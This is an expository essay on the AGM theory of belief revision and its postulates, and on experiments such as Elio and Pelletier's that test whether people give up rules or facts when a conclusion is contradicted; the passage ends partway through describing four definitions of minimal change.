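# Do people revise their beliefs as formal theories say, and why it matters for AI

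## The AGM theory of belief revision

Belief revision is the study of how an agent (a person, a database or a computer program) changes its beliefs when it learns something new, especially something that contradicts what it already believes. Philosophers, logicians and computer scientists all work on the subject, and since the mid-1980s most of them have extended or disputed a single formal theory. The theory is called AGM after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. Its core is a short list of conditions, called postulates, that a rational change of belief must satisfy.

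The postulates describe how an agent ought to revise its beliefs. Whether people revise that way is a question for psychology, but it also matters for AI. A system that helps someone with a task needs a record of what that person believes (a user model), and it has to change the record when the person learns something. Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues (2025), in *How Do People Revise Inconsistent Beliefs?*, warn that if the system follows the classical principles, its record may drift away from what the user actually thinks.

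### One contradiction, several ways out

Suppose you believe that if a drink contains sugar, it gives you energy. You also believe that this drink contains sugar. You drink it and get no energy.

Logic establishes that the rule, the fact and the observation cannot all be true, but it doesn't settle which to give up. You might give up the rule, since a pinch of sugar may be too little to matter, or the fact, since labels can be wrong. If you can't tell which is wrong, you might give up both.

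Let s stand for "this drink contains sugar" and e for "this drink gives energy". The rule, as it applies to this drink, is s → e, which is false only if the drink contains sugar and gives no energy. The news is ¬e, "not e". The full rule covers every drink, so if you give it up, you also lose predictions about all the others. Whether that is a bigger change than giving up s depends on how one measures change, and different measures give different answers.

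### Belief sets and the three operations

In AGM theory a belief set, K, represents everything the agent believes, including whatever follows logically from it. Cn(A) stands for all the logical consequences of a collection of sentences A, so a belief set satisfies K = Cn(K). Here K is Cn({s, s → e}), which contains e and infinitely many trivial sentences such as "this drink contains sugar or Rome is in Peru". Nobody has infinitely many sentences in mind, but the philosopher Isaac Levi, whose work in the 1970s supplied much of the framework, replied that a belief set contains what someone is committed to believing, which is more than they actually think (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Logic of Belief Revision*, 2006).

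Three operations change a belief set:

- Expansion, K + p, adds the sentence p and removes nothing: K + p = Cn(K ∪ {p}).
- Contraction, K ÷ p, removes p, together with enough other beliefs that p no longer follows, and adds nothing.
- Revision, K ∗ p, adds p and removes whatever it must to keep the result consistent.

Expansion is no use against a contradiction. In classical logic every sentence follows from a contradiction, so if you simply add ¬e to a belief set that contains e, you end up believing everything. Revision therefore has to make room before it adds. The Levi identity expresses this as an equation:

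K ∗ p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p

To revise by "no energy", a reasoner first stops believing "energy", a step called contraction, and then adds "no energy". Contraction is the only difficult step, because there are different ways to stop believing "energy".

*On the logic of theory change* (Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson, 1985) gives a general recipe called partial meet contraction. It takes the largest parts of K that do not imply e, selects the best of them, and keeps only what the selected parts have in common. In the drink example there are two largest parts. One consists of s and its consequences, and the other consists of "sugar if and only if energy" and its consequences. The second part includes "if it gives energy, it contains sugar" because anyone who believes that the drink contains sugar is also committed to that conditional, and giving up e does not require giving it up. The agent can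 select either part or both, which gives three possible results.

| What survives | After removing e | After adding ¬e |
|---|---|---|
| The fact | Cn({s}) | Sugar, no energy; the rule fails for this drink |
| The rule | Cn({s ↔ e}) | No sugar, no energy; the rule stands |
| Neither | Cn({e → s}) | No energy; no view on the sugar or the rule |

Contraction has postulates of its own, and the one that philosophers argue about most is recovery:

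K ⊆ (K ÷ p) + p

Under the recovery postulate, if you give up a belief and then add it back, you regain all your original beliefs. In the bottom row of the table, you have stopped believing in both the sugar and the rule, but you still hold the conditional e → s. If you now learn that the drink gave energy, you can infer s from the conditional, and s and e together give you all of K. If you had also dropped the conditional, you would violate recovery, because learning e would no longer restore s. Yet adding ¬e would leave you with the same beliefs as if you had kept the conditional, because e → s follows from ¬e. So a violation of recovery may not show up in a revision, and detecting one requires watching people give up a belief and then regain it.

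### The eight postulates for revision

The first six of the standard postulates below are basic. The last two, which Gärdenfors added as a supplement, concern information that arrives in two pieces.

| Postulate | In symbols | In plain words |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | K ∗ p = Cn(K ∗ p) | The agent believes whatever follows from its new beliefs. |
| Success | p ∈ K ∗ p | The agent believes the new information. |
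| Inclusion | K ∗ p ⊆ K + p | The agent ends up with nothing beyond the old beliefs, the new information and what follows from them together. |
| Preservation | If ¬p ∉ K, then K ⊆ K ∗ p | If the new information is consistent with the old beliefs, the agent gives up nothing. |
| Consistency | If p is consistent, so is K ∗ p | The agent never lands in a contradiction unless the new information is itself contradictory. |
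| Extensionality | If p and q are logically equivalent, K ∗ p = K ∗ q | The wording of the information makes no difference. |
| Superexpansion | K ∗ (p ∧ q) ⊆ (K ∗ p) + q | Learning p and q at once yields no belief that the agent would lack after learning p and simply adding q. |
| Subexpansion | If ¬q ∉ K ∗ p, then (K ∗ p) + q ⊆ K ∗ (p ∧ q) | If q is consistent with what the agent believes after learning p, learning both at once yields everything that learning p and adding q would. |

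Preservation is also called vacuity. The Stanford entry gives it as K ∗ p = K + p, while Bonanno's *A Kripke-Lewis semantics for belief update and belief revision* (2024) uses the form in the table. The two forms are equivalent given closure, success and inclusion.

Falakh, Rudolph and Sauerwald (2021), in *AGM Belief Revision, Semantically*, reduce the list to three principles in order of priority: accept the new information, stay consistent, and otherwise keep your prior beliefs. They add that the theory covers cases in which the new information is correct beyond doubt and only the old beliefs may be wrong. An AGM agent therefore cannot respond to the drink by doubting that it gave no energy. Success is the most controversial of the basic revision postulates, according to the Stanford entry, and philosophers have built counterexamples to several others.

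The postulates settle little in the drink example. Preservation doesn't apply, because ¬e conflicts with what the agent already believes. Inclusion excludes nothing, because K + ¬e already contains every sentence. For this one piece of information, the postulates require only that the agent believe ¬e, be consistent, and believe the consequences of its beliefs. The agent can do this by keeping its belief about the sugar, keeping the rule, or keeping neither. The postulates are more restrictive when we compare an agent's responses to different pieces of information, as a picture of possible situations shows.

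### Ranking the possible situations

One fact about sugar and one about energy allow four situations: sugar and energy, sugar without energy, energy without sugar, or neither. Logicians call such complete situations possible worlds. Grove (1988), in *Two modellings for theory change*, arranged the worlds in nested spheres, with those that fit the agent's present beliefs at the centre and less plausible ones further out. The computer scientists Hirofumi Katsuno and Alberto Mendelzon later worked out a version for propositional logic with finitely many basic sentences. It represents the spheres as a plausibility ordering, in which the agent can compare any two worlds and ties are allowed.

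Revision then takes four steps.

1. Rank the situations, with 0 for those that fit what the agent believes now and higher numbers for less plausible ones.
2. Strike out every situation in which the new information is false.
3. Among those left, keep the ones with the lowest number.
4. Believe exactly what is true in all the situations kept.

Before you learn that the drink gave you no energy, your beliefs fit only one situation, sugar and energy, so it gets rank 0. The news rules out both situations with energy. Your new beliefs depend on how you had ranked the other two, sugar without energy and neither sugar nor energy.

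| Situation | Ranking A | Ranking B | Ranking C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sugar, energy | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sugar, no energy | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| No sugar, no energy | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| No sugar, energy | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Result of learning "no energy" | Drop the rule | Drop the fact | Suspend judgement on both |

People with rankings A, B and C start with identical beliefs. Their beliefs diverge only when they learn something that contradicts what they believed, and all three satisfy every postulate.

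This procedure satisfies the postulates. Success holds because step 2 leaves only situations in which the news is true. Consistency holds because at least one situation remains unless the news is a contradiction. Preservation holds because, if the news fits your old beliefs, some situations ranked 0 remain and step 3 keeps exactly those, so you lose no beliefs. Extensionality holds because equivalent sentences are true in the same situations. For the last two postulates, suppose q is true in some of the situations that step 3 keeps after you learn p. Those in which q is true are also the most plausible situations in which p and q are both true, so it makes no difference whether you learn q with p or after it.

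The converse is the more striking result. Any revision operation that satisfies all eight postulates corresponds to some ranking of this kind. The Stanford entry credits the proof for spheres to Grove, and Falakh and colleagues describe Katsuno and Mendelzon's counterpart for rankings. To follow the postulates just is to revise as if from a plausibility ordering. (The match is less tidy in some other logics. In Horn logic, a restricted language common in computing, some operations satisfy the postulates although no transitive ranking produces them.)

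A single ranking also determines how you would respond to any other news. Suppose you learn, before you drink, that there is no sugar in the glass. Under ranking B you will now expect no energy, but under ranking A the two sugarless situations tie, so you will have no expectation about energy either way. An experimenter who gives someone one contradiction and records one answer therefore learns something about that person's ranking but almost nothing about whether the person obeys the postulates.

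The AGM postulates also do not guarantee that changes will be small. Suppose you rank possibilities at only two levels, 0 for those that fit all your present beliefs and 1 for the rest. When new information contradicts your beliefs, you would then keep only that information and its consequences. Learning that a drink you expected to enjoy was disappointing would make you drop your belief that Paris is in France. The Stanford entry points out that this operation satisfies the AGM postulates, and that logicians have since proposed extra conditions to protect beliefs unrelated to the new information. AGM does not define what counts as a small change, though people often describe it as the theory of minimal change. *Reason maintenance and belief revision* presents this as deliberate, since the axioms were meant to avoid commitment to any particular measure.

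### Entrenchment

An agent can rank its beliefs, rather than situations, by how reluctantly it would give them up. Gärdenfors called this ordering epistemic entrenchment. Here p ≤ q means that p is at most as entrenched as q, and p < q means that q is strictly more entrenched. The ordering must be transitive. If p implies q, then p ≤ q, because the agent cannot give up q and keep p. For any p and q, either p ≤ (p ∧ q) or q ≤ (p ∧ q), because giving up a conjunction means giving up at least one of its parts. Sentences the agent does not believe rank lowest, and only logical truths rank highest.

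In contraction, an agent that gives up p (where p is not a logical truth) keeps a belief q exactly if p < (p ∨ q). In the drink example, you keep the rule if it is more entrenched than e, since "e or the rule" is logically equivalent to the rule. You keep the fact if "sugar or energy" is more entrenched than e. You can't keep both, because the rule and "sugar or energy" together are equivalent to e, so by the condition on conjunctions at least one of them is no more entrenched than e. If that is the rule, you lose the rule, and if it is "sugar or energy", you lose the fact. If they tie, you lose both. These are the same three outcomes as before, because entrenchment and plausibility orderings generate exactly the same class of revisions. How entrenched a belief is depends on the most plausible situation in which it is false. The less plausible that situation is, the more entrenched the belief.

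Gärdenfors also thought that beliefs with little explanatory power should be less entrenched, so an agent forced to choose should generally keep natural laws and give up single facts. In the drink example, that means keeping the rule and concluding that the drink contained no sugar. But this advice is not part of the postulates, so someone who keeps the fact and drops the rule violates none of them.

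### Belief bases

A belief set makes no distinction between beliefs the agent learned and those it could merely derive. The logician Sven Ove Hansson and others developed an alternative that starts from a belief base, a finite list of beliefs that the agent holds in their own right. The agent also believes whatever follows from the list, but drops a derived belief once the list no longer supports it.

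Say that Ana has read the label and knows the rule about sugar, so her base is {s, s → e}. Ben has read the same label, and a friend has told him that this drink gave her energy, so his base is {s, e}. The two bases have the same consequences, so Ana and Ben have the same belief set. Now both learn that the label was wrong and there is no sugar. Ana loses her only reason to expect energy, but Ben still has his friend's word. AGM theory can reproduce this difference only by giving Ana and Ben different rankings, whereas with bases the difference comes from what each of them learned.

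If Ana and Ben instead learn that the drink gives no energy, Ben drops e and keeps his belief that the drink contains sugar. The smallest part of Ana's base that implies e is {s, s → e}, so she must remove either the fact s or the rule s → e. Vasileiou and colleagues note that classical belief base revision treats these two choices as equally valid.

Recovery fails for belief bases. Suppose Ana gives up e by dropping s, and then learns that the drink did give energy. Her base is now {s → e, e}, and her belief that the drink contained sugar does not come back. Most people would say that it shouldn't, since many things other than sugar can give energy.

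### Revision and update

The AGM theory assumes that the world does not change while the agent learns more about it. Katsuno and Mendelzon's *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it* (1992) calls this case revision and distinguishes it from update, in which the world has changed and the agent's beliefs must change to match. Most changes to databases are updates. A payroll clerk who enters a raise, for example, is recording a new salary, not correcting an error about the old one. The chapter claims that the AGM postulates need drastic modification before they fit such cases.

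In an example from Bonanno, an agent stands outside two rooms, A and B, and believes that the lights are either both on or both off. A camera snapshot shows that the light in B is on, and nobody has entered either room. The agent should conclude that the light in A is on too. This illustrates preservation, because the news is consistent with the agent's original belief and so the agent keeps that belief. In a second version, instead of seeing a snapshot, the agent watches a robot enter room B, where a motion sensor turns on the light if it is off. The agent again learns that the light in B is on, but it should conclude nothing about A, because both lights may have been off before the robot entered, in which case only B's is on now.

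In revision, the agent looks for the most plausible situations overall in which the news is true. In update, it takes each situation it considered possible, works out how that situation would look after the change, and believes whatever holds in all the results. In the robot example, the agent therefore rightly gives up a belief that the news did not contradict.

Experiments can misjudge participants when a new statement could describe either how things have always been or a change. "The drink gives no energy" may mean that the drink never gave energy, or it may suggest that the drink has gone flat since somebody read the label. A participant who takes it the second way can violate preservation and still be rational.

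### A standard of rationality, and its appeal to AI

Gärdenfors came to AGM theory from work on rational changes of belief and on conditional sentences. Alchourrón and Makinson came to it from studying changes in legal codes, including which other regulations must go when a legislature repeals one. They were not trying to predict how people revise their beliefs. Their 1985 paper gives a mathematical proof that an operation is a partial meet contraction exactly when it satisfies Gärdenfors's postulates for contraction.

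Camargo (2026), in *Study on Quantitative Dynamic Epistemic Logic for Belief Revision*, concludes that because AGM is normative, if real people break its postulates, their revisions are irrational and do not refute the theory. This defends AGM against evidence that only shows what people do. It is a much weaker defence against a case like the robot, in which the person who breaks a postulate seems to be reasoning well.

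Computer scientists also had reasons to study belief revision, since programmers had needed to change databases without corrupting them since the beginning of computing. In 1979 Jon Doyle described truth maintenance systems, programs that record the reasons for each belief so that they can withdraw it when those reasons fail. During the 1980s researchers proposed many revision procedures, each tied to a particular way of storing sentences. *From Doyle to AGM* (Almeida and Casals, 2026) traces the interest in a more abstract approach to Allen Newell, an AI pioneer who argued in 1982 that one can describe an intelligent system by what it knows and wants, without mentioning its internal code. AGM theory describes changes of belief in this way. It treats a revision procedure as a black box and sets conditions on its output.

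Almeida and Casals also describe the drawbacks of this abstraction. Belief sets are infinite, so no machine can store every sentence in one, which is one reason implementers turned to belief bases. Exact revision is computationally intractable in the worst case. A program also needs an entrenchment ordering or something equivalent before it can revise at all, and the theory offers little guidance on how to obtain one from users, data or experts.

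## What an experiment can and cannot show about the theory

The AGM postulates are conditions on belief sets, which nobody has observed directly. A psychologist gives volunteers written instructions and records their answers. Before those answers can count for or against a postulate, she has to assume a good deal about how the volunteers understood the instructions and arrived at their answers.

### From a postulate to a prediction

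Preservation requires people to keep their existing beliefs when new information is consistent with them. To test this, an experimenter could tell people that if a drink contains sugar, it gives energy, then add that this drink contains sugar, and ask what they now believe. They should keep the rule and also expect the drink to give energy. Those who start to doubt the rule have violated preservation only if they believed the rule to begin with, understood "if" as a logician does, and saw what follows from the two statements.

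Experimenters can't give participants beliefs directly, so they ask them to accept sentences as true. In *Belief Change as Propositional Update*, Elio and Pelletier (1997) acknowledge that accepting a sentence on instruction is not necessarily believing it, but they treat the two as the same for simplicity. However, a participant who comes to doubt a rule they never believed has not given up a belief.

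The new information raises the same difficulty. In Elio and Pelletier's first experiment, every answer on offer included it, so participants could not violate the success postulate even if they doubted it. Someone who doubts the information still learns that the experimenter said it. But as Camargo notes, AGM revision covers only the content of a report, not the fact that somebody made it.

People can respond to new information in more ways outside the laboratory. *Credible Information, Allowable Information and Belief Revision* (Bonanno, 2019) distinguishes information that an agent believes from information it rejects and information it takes seriously without believing. In one example, a detective thinks Ann is innocent because of her impeccable past, then finds evidence against her. He may stop believing in her innocence without coming to believe in her guilt. If an experiment's answer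 sheet offered only theories in which Ann did it, he would appear to believe she was guilty.

Another difficulty is that people use "if" in several ways. Elio and Pelletier point out that it can express the logician's s → e, but also statistical tendencies, causes, promises and plans ("if it doesn't rain tomorrow, we will play golf"). Suppose a participant takes the sugar rule to mean that sugary drinks usually give energy, and so expects energy from this drink without being sure of it. When the drink gives none, the experimenter sees a contradiction and expects the participant to give up a belief. The participant thinks the drink is an exception, which is consistent with both the rule and the fact. Preservation then requires keeping both, but the experimenter will mark that answer as inconsistent.

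People also miss some consequences of their beliefs. Levi treats a belief set as a person's commitments, so on his reading someone who fails to draw a conclusion hasn't violated closure. Almost no experiment could then refute closure. Missed consequences also make the other postulates harder to test, because a participant who overlooks a conflict sees no reason to revise. Elio and Pelletier dealt with this in their first experiment by printing the conclusion next to the premises.

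In earlier work, participants first accepted a statement of the form "p if and only if q" and then learned p. Only about 72% concluded q, compared with 98% in a similar study that posed the problem as plain deduction. When the statement read "either both or neither" and came with a science-fiction story, 56% failed to conclude q. These participants called q uncertain and the original statement uncertain or unbelievable. This appears to violate preservation, because p contradicted nothing they had accepted. But they could also have given these answers because they lost track of the logic or never quite believed the statement.

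So a surprising answer can always be explained in more than one way. In *When is an Example a Counterexample?*, Pacuit, Pedersen and Romeijn (2013) argue that it is often unclear whether a philosopher's invented case refutes the theory or only misapplies it, and that AGM offers little guidance on how to apply it. Laboratory cases have the same problem.

### Why a single choice cannot refute the postulates

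The obvious experiment is to give someone a contradiction and see which beliefs they drop. Even if all the assumptions hold, no consistent answer can violate the postulates.

Let K be a consistent belief set and p a piece of news that contradicts it, so that ¬p is in K. Let H be any consistent, logically closed set of sentences that contains p. H can be as strange as you like. Then some revision operation satisfies all eight postulates and gives K ∗ p = H. To build it, rank the possible situations:

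- Rank 0: the situations in which everything in K is true.
- Rank 1: the situations in which everything in H is true.
- Rank 2: all the others.

The top two ranks, 0 and 1, share no situations, because p is false throughout rank 0 and true throughout rank 1. Revising by p removes every situation in which p is false, which is all of rank 0 and none of rank 1. The most plausible situations left are therefore exactly those of rank 1, and the agent believes what is true in all of them, which is H. Every ranking yields an operation that satisfies the postulates, so this ranking does too.

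The postulates permit conclusions that most people would call mad. In the drink example, you might also believe that the shop next door is open. You then learn that the drink gave you no energy, and you conclude that it contained no sugar and that the shop has closed. This conclusion obeys every postulate if "sugar, energy, shop open" has rank 0, "no sugar, no energy, shop closed" has rank 1 and the other six situations have rank 2.

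Economists have a similar problem when they use revealed-preference theory to infer what people prefer from what they pick, because one purchase can't show that a shopper is inconsistent. Bonanno applies the theory to belief revision by treating the news as a menu of situations, the situations a person then considers possible as the choice, and plausibility as the preference. Bonanno's *A characterization of sequential equilibrium in terms of AGM belief revision* gives the general result for finitely many situations. A set of observed revisions from one starting point fits the AGM postulates exactly when a single plausibility ranking fits all of them.

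### Answers that could count against the postulates

A single answer can refute AGM when the news p is consistent with the old beliefs K. In that case, inclusion and preservation together require the new belief set to be K + p, so any other result violates at least one of them. *Belief Revision and Rational Inference* calls these revisions mild and calls a revision severe when the news contradicts K.

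An experimenter can test extensionality by telling some people that a drink contains neither sugar nor caffeine, and others that it is false that the drink contains sugar or caffeine. The two sentences are equivalent, so anyone who obeys the postulates must respond to both in the same way. If the experimenter assigns the sentences at random, the two groups' answers should have the same distribution apart from random variation. A difference beyond that would count against extensionality, provided that people understood both sentences.

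When news contradicts what participants believe, experimenters have to compare their responses to different pieces of news. Suppose you believe that a drink's only sweetener is sugar, and that if it isn't sugar, it is honey, syrup or stevia. You learn that it isn't sugar and conclude that it is honey. Under AGM, you would also have to conclude that it is honey if you had instead learned that it was honey or syrup, because removing stevia, which you had not picked, can't change your pick. Economists call this condition Arrow's axiom, and the textbook *Game Theory* (2015) includes an exercise to prove that AGM revision satisfies it. A participant who switches to syrup has violated superexpansion or subexpansion, unless the mention of syrup seemed like a hint.

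Here it isn't enough to compare group averages. Suppose a third of the participants hold each of these rankings, once sugar is out of the question:

| Share | Most plausible | Next | Least plausible |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | Honey | Syrup | Stevia |
| One third | Syrup | Stevia | Honey |
| One third | Stevia | Honey | Syrup |

Two thirds of participants might conclude honey from "honey or syrup", syrup from "syrup or stevia", and stevia from "honey or stevia". No single ranking fits these majority answers, even if every participant obeys the postulates. To test whether individuals obey them, an experimenter has to put all three questions to the same person.

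The questions also have to be alternatives ("suppose you had learned this instead") rather than a sequence. As *Belief Revision and Rational Inference* observes, wherever a postulate mentions more than one revision, each starts from the same belief set. Someone who has answered one question may have changed their mind, and then their next answer starts from a different belief set. Pacuit and colleagues note that if the second piece of news contradicts what the agent believes after the first, the eight postulates do not constrain how the two steps relate.

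### Belief bases are easier to refute

The person who decided that the shop had closed satisfies AGM but not the theories built on belief bases. On Hansson's account, an agent may drop a belief from its base only if that belief helps to imply the belief it is giving up. If your base consists of the rule, the fact about sugar and "the shop is open", only the rule and the fact help to imply the belief about energy, so you may drop either or both but must keep "the shop is open". A single answer can therefore refute the theory, which makes it a good theory to test for experimenters such as Vasileiou and colleagues, who ask whether people change more than a contradiction requires.

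It is hard to know what is in someone's belief base. Pacuit and colleagues describe two closed boxes with a coin in each. Ann, an expert on the first coin, reports tails, and Bob, an expert on the second, also reports tails. Then Charles, whom you trust more than either of them, tells you that the first coin is heads up. It seems you should still believe Bob, since Charles said nothing about the second coin, unless you have reason to think that the coins or the reports are connected. In that case, Ann's mistake may be grounds for doubting Bob too. An experimenter who listed the reports but left out the suspected connection would record a sensible change of belief as an unnecessary one.

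### Measures of minimal change

An experimenter may prefer to test the idea that people change their beliefs as little as they can. That requires a measure of change, and the table below shows the results of three measures for the drink. The last row assumes that you also have a second drink. You know only that it contains sugar, so you expect it to give you energy because of the rule.

| What one counts | Cost of dropping the rule | Cost of dropping the fact | Smaller change |
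|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic facts that change (Dalal) | 1 | 2 | Drop the rule |
| Explicit beliefs dropped or added (Harman) | 3 | 3 | Tie |
| Share of old consequences lost | Three quarters | Half | Drop the fact |

In 1988 the computer scientist Mukesh Dalal proposed that an agent who gets new information should move to the situations that fit it and differ in the fewest atomic facts from one the agent had considered possible. Suppose you believe that there is sugar, and that if there is sugar there is energy. You then learn that there is no energy. "Sugar, no energy" differs from your original situation, "sugar, energy", in one fact, while "no sugar, no energy" differs in two. So you keep the belief about sugar and give up the rule.

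This depends on the vocabulary. The same four situations can be described by whether the drink contains sugar and whether sugar and energy match, meaning that both are present or both are absent. You then start out believing that the drink contains sugar and that the two match. "Sugar, no energy" changes only the match, and "no sugar, no energy" changes only the sugar, so the measure gives a tie, though neither the situations nor the news has changed.

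In 1986 the philosopher Gilbert Harman suggested counting the explicit beliefs that a person adds and drops. You explicitly believe the rule, the fact and "energy". Whether you give up the rule or the fact, you also drop "energy" and add "no energy", which makes three changes. Giving up both makes four, so this measure excludes suspending judgement on both, which belief-base theories allow. Elio and Pelletier give an example in which the two ways of counting differ more. You believe that whenever your colleague is in New York and the Rangers are playing at home, she stays at the Westin hotel. You also believe that she is in New York and that the Rangers are playing at home. The hotel tells you she isn't there. By Dalal's measure, you go on believing that she is in New York and that there is a game. If you instead keep as many of the three sentences as possible, you can drop any one of them,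 and the three options agree only that at least one of the two facts is true.

Counting lost inferences favours keeping the rule because the rule also supports inferences about other cases. Suppose logically equivalent sentences count as one belief. If you knew about only this drink, half of your old consequences would survive whichever belief you gave up. Once you know about the second drink, giving up the rule also loses the energy you expected from that one, and only a quarter survive. This is close to Gärdenfors's reason for entrenching laws. But the count assumes that nothing replaces the rule. Elio and Pelletier suggest that people might instead add a condition or an exception to it. A rule that held for every drink but this one would still predict energy from the second drink, so the two options would tie again.

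Minimal change can also be defined without counting beliefs. Schulte (2001), in *Minimal Belief Change and the Pareto Principle*, borrows a test from decision theory, on which a change is minimal if no alternative improves on it in one respect without being worse in another. Keeping the fact and keeping the rule each save beliefs that the other loses, so neither is better by this test. He shows that this standard is weaker than the AGM postulates. Rott, in *Two Dogmas of Belief Revision*, argues that theories of belief revision do not rest on minimal change, though their advocates often say they do. If he is right, an experiment in which people make needlessly large changes is evidence against a particular measure of change but not against the postulates.

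### Describing people and correcting them

Some logicians offer formal systems as models of how people actually reason, and evidence can count for or against those models. Researchers can test whether people follow a system's principles, or whether the system predicts something psychologists have already found.

Philosophers have done the latter with belief bias, the tendency to hold on to existing beliefs and reject information that contradicts them. They compared two systems. In preferential logic, a reasoner concludes whatever holds in the most normal situations that fit the premises, and may withdraw a conclusion when more premises arrive. In screened revision, a variant of AGM, the agent first checks new information against a core of protected beliefs and ignores it if the two conflict. Screened revision fits belief bias better. In their view, this is because people in reasoning experiments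 are mostly managing their beliefs in light of background knowledge, so preferential logic is an inadequate model of what they do.

Ordinary AGM revision fails the same test because the success postulate requires the agent to believe whatever it learns. But screened revision does better partly because it rules out so little. A modeller can explain any refusal to believe new information afterwards by putting the right belief in the protected core. The model can be tested by identifying the core beforehand, or by checking its other prediction, that people who reject new information keep all their beliefs unchanged. Bonanno's detective doesn't fit that prediction, because he declines to believe that Ann is guilty but stops believing that she is innocent.

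Defenders of AGM can accept all of this and reply, as Camargo does, that the theory is normative. The reply is sound up to a point, since people's mistakes in long division don't count against arithmetic. But we can check a long division by multiplying, and there is no comparable check on preservation. Much of its support comes from the sense that a reasonable person would comply with it. Elio and Pelletier point out that formal theorists sometimes appeal to human rationality, for instance when they reject a rival's representation of beliefs because no human mind could hold it. Theorists who argue that way can't dismiss evidence about people when it goes against them.

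A mistake that a participant makes in a hurry is not evidence about how people ought to reason. Evidence against a postulate is harder to dismiss when it comes from a participant who understands both the postulate and the case, and on reflection still thinks it right to break the postulate.

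## Experiments on which belief people give up

When people draw a conclusion from a rule and a fact and are then told that the conclusion is false, most give up the rule, at least if it is about something unfamiliar. Elio and Pelletier found this in their 1997 paper, which reports five experiments with students at the University of Alberta. This result goes against Gärdenfors's advice to keep laws and give up single facts.

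### Rule or fact

In the first experiment, 120 students each solved two problems. In the forward problem, as I will call it, the conclusion follows from a rule and the fact that its condition is met (modus ponens). For example, any cave with a Pheek in it has underground water, and this cave has a Pheek, so it has water. The student then learns that it has no water. In the backward problem, the conclusion follows from a rule and the fact that its consequence is false (modus tollens). For example, any ruin with a force field has aliens called Pylons living in it, and the tallest ruin has no Pylons, so it has no force field. The student then learns that it does have one.

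Half the students read stories like these, and the other half read nonsense, such as "If Lex's have a P, then they also have an R". Everyone chose among three answers.

| Answer | Forward, nonsense | Forward, story | Backward, nonsense | Backward, story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the rule, reject the fact | 25% | 14% | 33% | 17% |
| Reject the rule, become unsure of the fact | 38% | 29% | 38% | 54% |
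| Reject the rule, keep the fact | 37% | 58% | 28% | 29% |

Overall, 78% of the answers rejected the rule and 22% kept it. This exaggerates the preference for rejecting the rule, because two of the three possible answers did so, and a student who guessed would have kept it only a third of the time. Students who read nonsense kept the rule in 29% of their answers, which is close to guessing, while those who read stories kept it in about 16%. So people seem to give up the rule when it sounds like a claim about how some world works, and not simply because it contains the word "if".

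Elio and Pelletier's explanation is that the stories came as reports from a scientific team on an alien world, so students may have taken the fact as an observation and the rule as a hypothesis about observations. If a law only summarizes the data, it makes no sense to reject the data to keep the law.

The difficulty of the deduction doesn't seem to fully explain why students rejected the rules. Keeping the rule about caves requires reasoning backwards from "no water" to "no Pheek", which many people find difficult. But in the backward problem, keeping the rule takes only the easy inference from "force field" to "Pylons", and most students still rejected the rule.

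The instructions may also have influenced the students' answers. They told students that the earlier knowledge contained no mistakes, that the later knowledge was also true, and that the world had not changed in between. Taken literally, these statements can't all be true. A student trying to follow them as closely as possible would treat the rule as generally true with an exception in this case, and the closest answer on the sheet was to disbelieve the rule. Elio and Pelletier concede that the instructions may have looked inconsistent, but they report similar results from later studies that described the starting statements only as things believed to be true.

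In the second experiment, 43 students read nonsense problems with five possible answers. About a quarter again kept the rule and rejected the fact. In the forward problem, the most common answer was to reject only the rule (35%), and another 14% rejected both the rule and the fact. In the backward problem, the most common answer was to become unsure of both (44%, compared with 16% in the forward problem). Elio and Pelletier count rejecting both as inconsistent, because in propositional logic "if p then q" is false only when p is true. But their rule covered every Lex, so it could be false because of some other Lex, which makes rejecting both excessive but not contradictory.

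The third experiment used everyday material. In one example, the rule was that a photography club admits non-students if it receives student fees and charges dues. The club did both, but its by-laws excluded non-students. The 35 participants, all students, could reject the rule or reject one or both of the facts, and 82% of their choices rejected the rule. With only two answers, guessing would give 50%, so this is better evidence of a preference than the first experiment. It made no difference whether the experimenters stated the conclusion or left participants to draw it, or whether the rule concerned one case or all cases of a kind.

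### Conclusions that lose their support

The third experiment also included problems in which one conclusion led to another. Suppose you believe that it rained, that if it rained the pitch is wet, and that if the pitch is wet the match is off. Then you learn that the pitch is dry. You have to give up either the belief that it rained or the rule connecting rain to the pitch, but you can still believe the match is off.

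In problems of this form, people treated the last conclusion as uncertain in 81% of their choices. In 52% of all choices they did so while rejecting the rule that led to the contradicted belief, and in 29% while rejecting the fact. They kept the conclusion in the other 19%. Elio and Pelletier note that this is a bigger change than consistency requires, and suggest that people care more about which beliefs depend on which than about how many they change.

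An AGM agent could give either answer, but belief bases make a more specific prediction. If you only derived "the match is off", you give it up when you lose its support. If it is one of your explicit beliefs, you must keep it under Hansson's account, because it does nothing to support the belief that the pitch is wet. The experimenters listed the conclusion among the starting beliefs in half the problems, and students answered the same way in both halves. Apparently they remembered that it was a conclusion even when it was listed. Doyle's truth maintenance systems, which store the reasons for each belief, would give the same answer.

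### Four definitions of minimal change

In the last two experiments, Elio and Pelletier tested whether people follow any of four formal definitions of minimal change, all proposed by computer scientists in the 1980s. Each definition specifies which of the situations that fit the new information an agent should treat as possible. One example problem for each definition shows how it works.

Dalal's definition from the previous section counts the facts that change. Say you believe that A, B, C and D are either all true or all false, and then you learn that A is true and that C and D are false. You need to change only A if you start from "all false", but both C and D if you start from "all true". The definition requires the fewest changes, so you start from "all false" and conclude that B is false.

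Under Alexander Borgida's definition, you take each situation you had thought possible, find the situations closest to it that fit the new information, and keep them all. Suppose you believe that A and B are true and D is false, and you have no view about C. You then learn that A and B are false and that exactly one of C and D is true. If C was true, the closest situation has C true and D false. If C was false, you have to change either C or D, and both changes are equally small. Borgida's definition therefore leaves open which of C and D is true. Under Dalal's definition, you conclude that C is true, because that requires the fewest changes overall.

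Ken Satoh's definition rules out a change only if another possible change would alter some, but not all, of the same facts and no others. Suppose you believe that A, B and C are all true, then learn that either only A is false or only B and C are. Under Dalal's definition, which counts the changed facts, you would give up A, because that is one change instead of two. Satoh's definition keeps both possibilities because neither change is part of the other.

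Under Andreas Weber's definition, you find the smallest changes to your beliefs that would fit the news, give up your old beliefs about every fact that any of those changes would alter, and then add the news. Say you believe A and B, and learn that at least one is false. Changing either one alone would be enough, so you give up both beliefs and conclude that at least one is false, possibly both. Under the other three definitions, you conclude that exactly one is false.

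The 120 students from the first experiment chose between two answers to each of five problems. Later, 43 other students chose among four answers.

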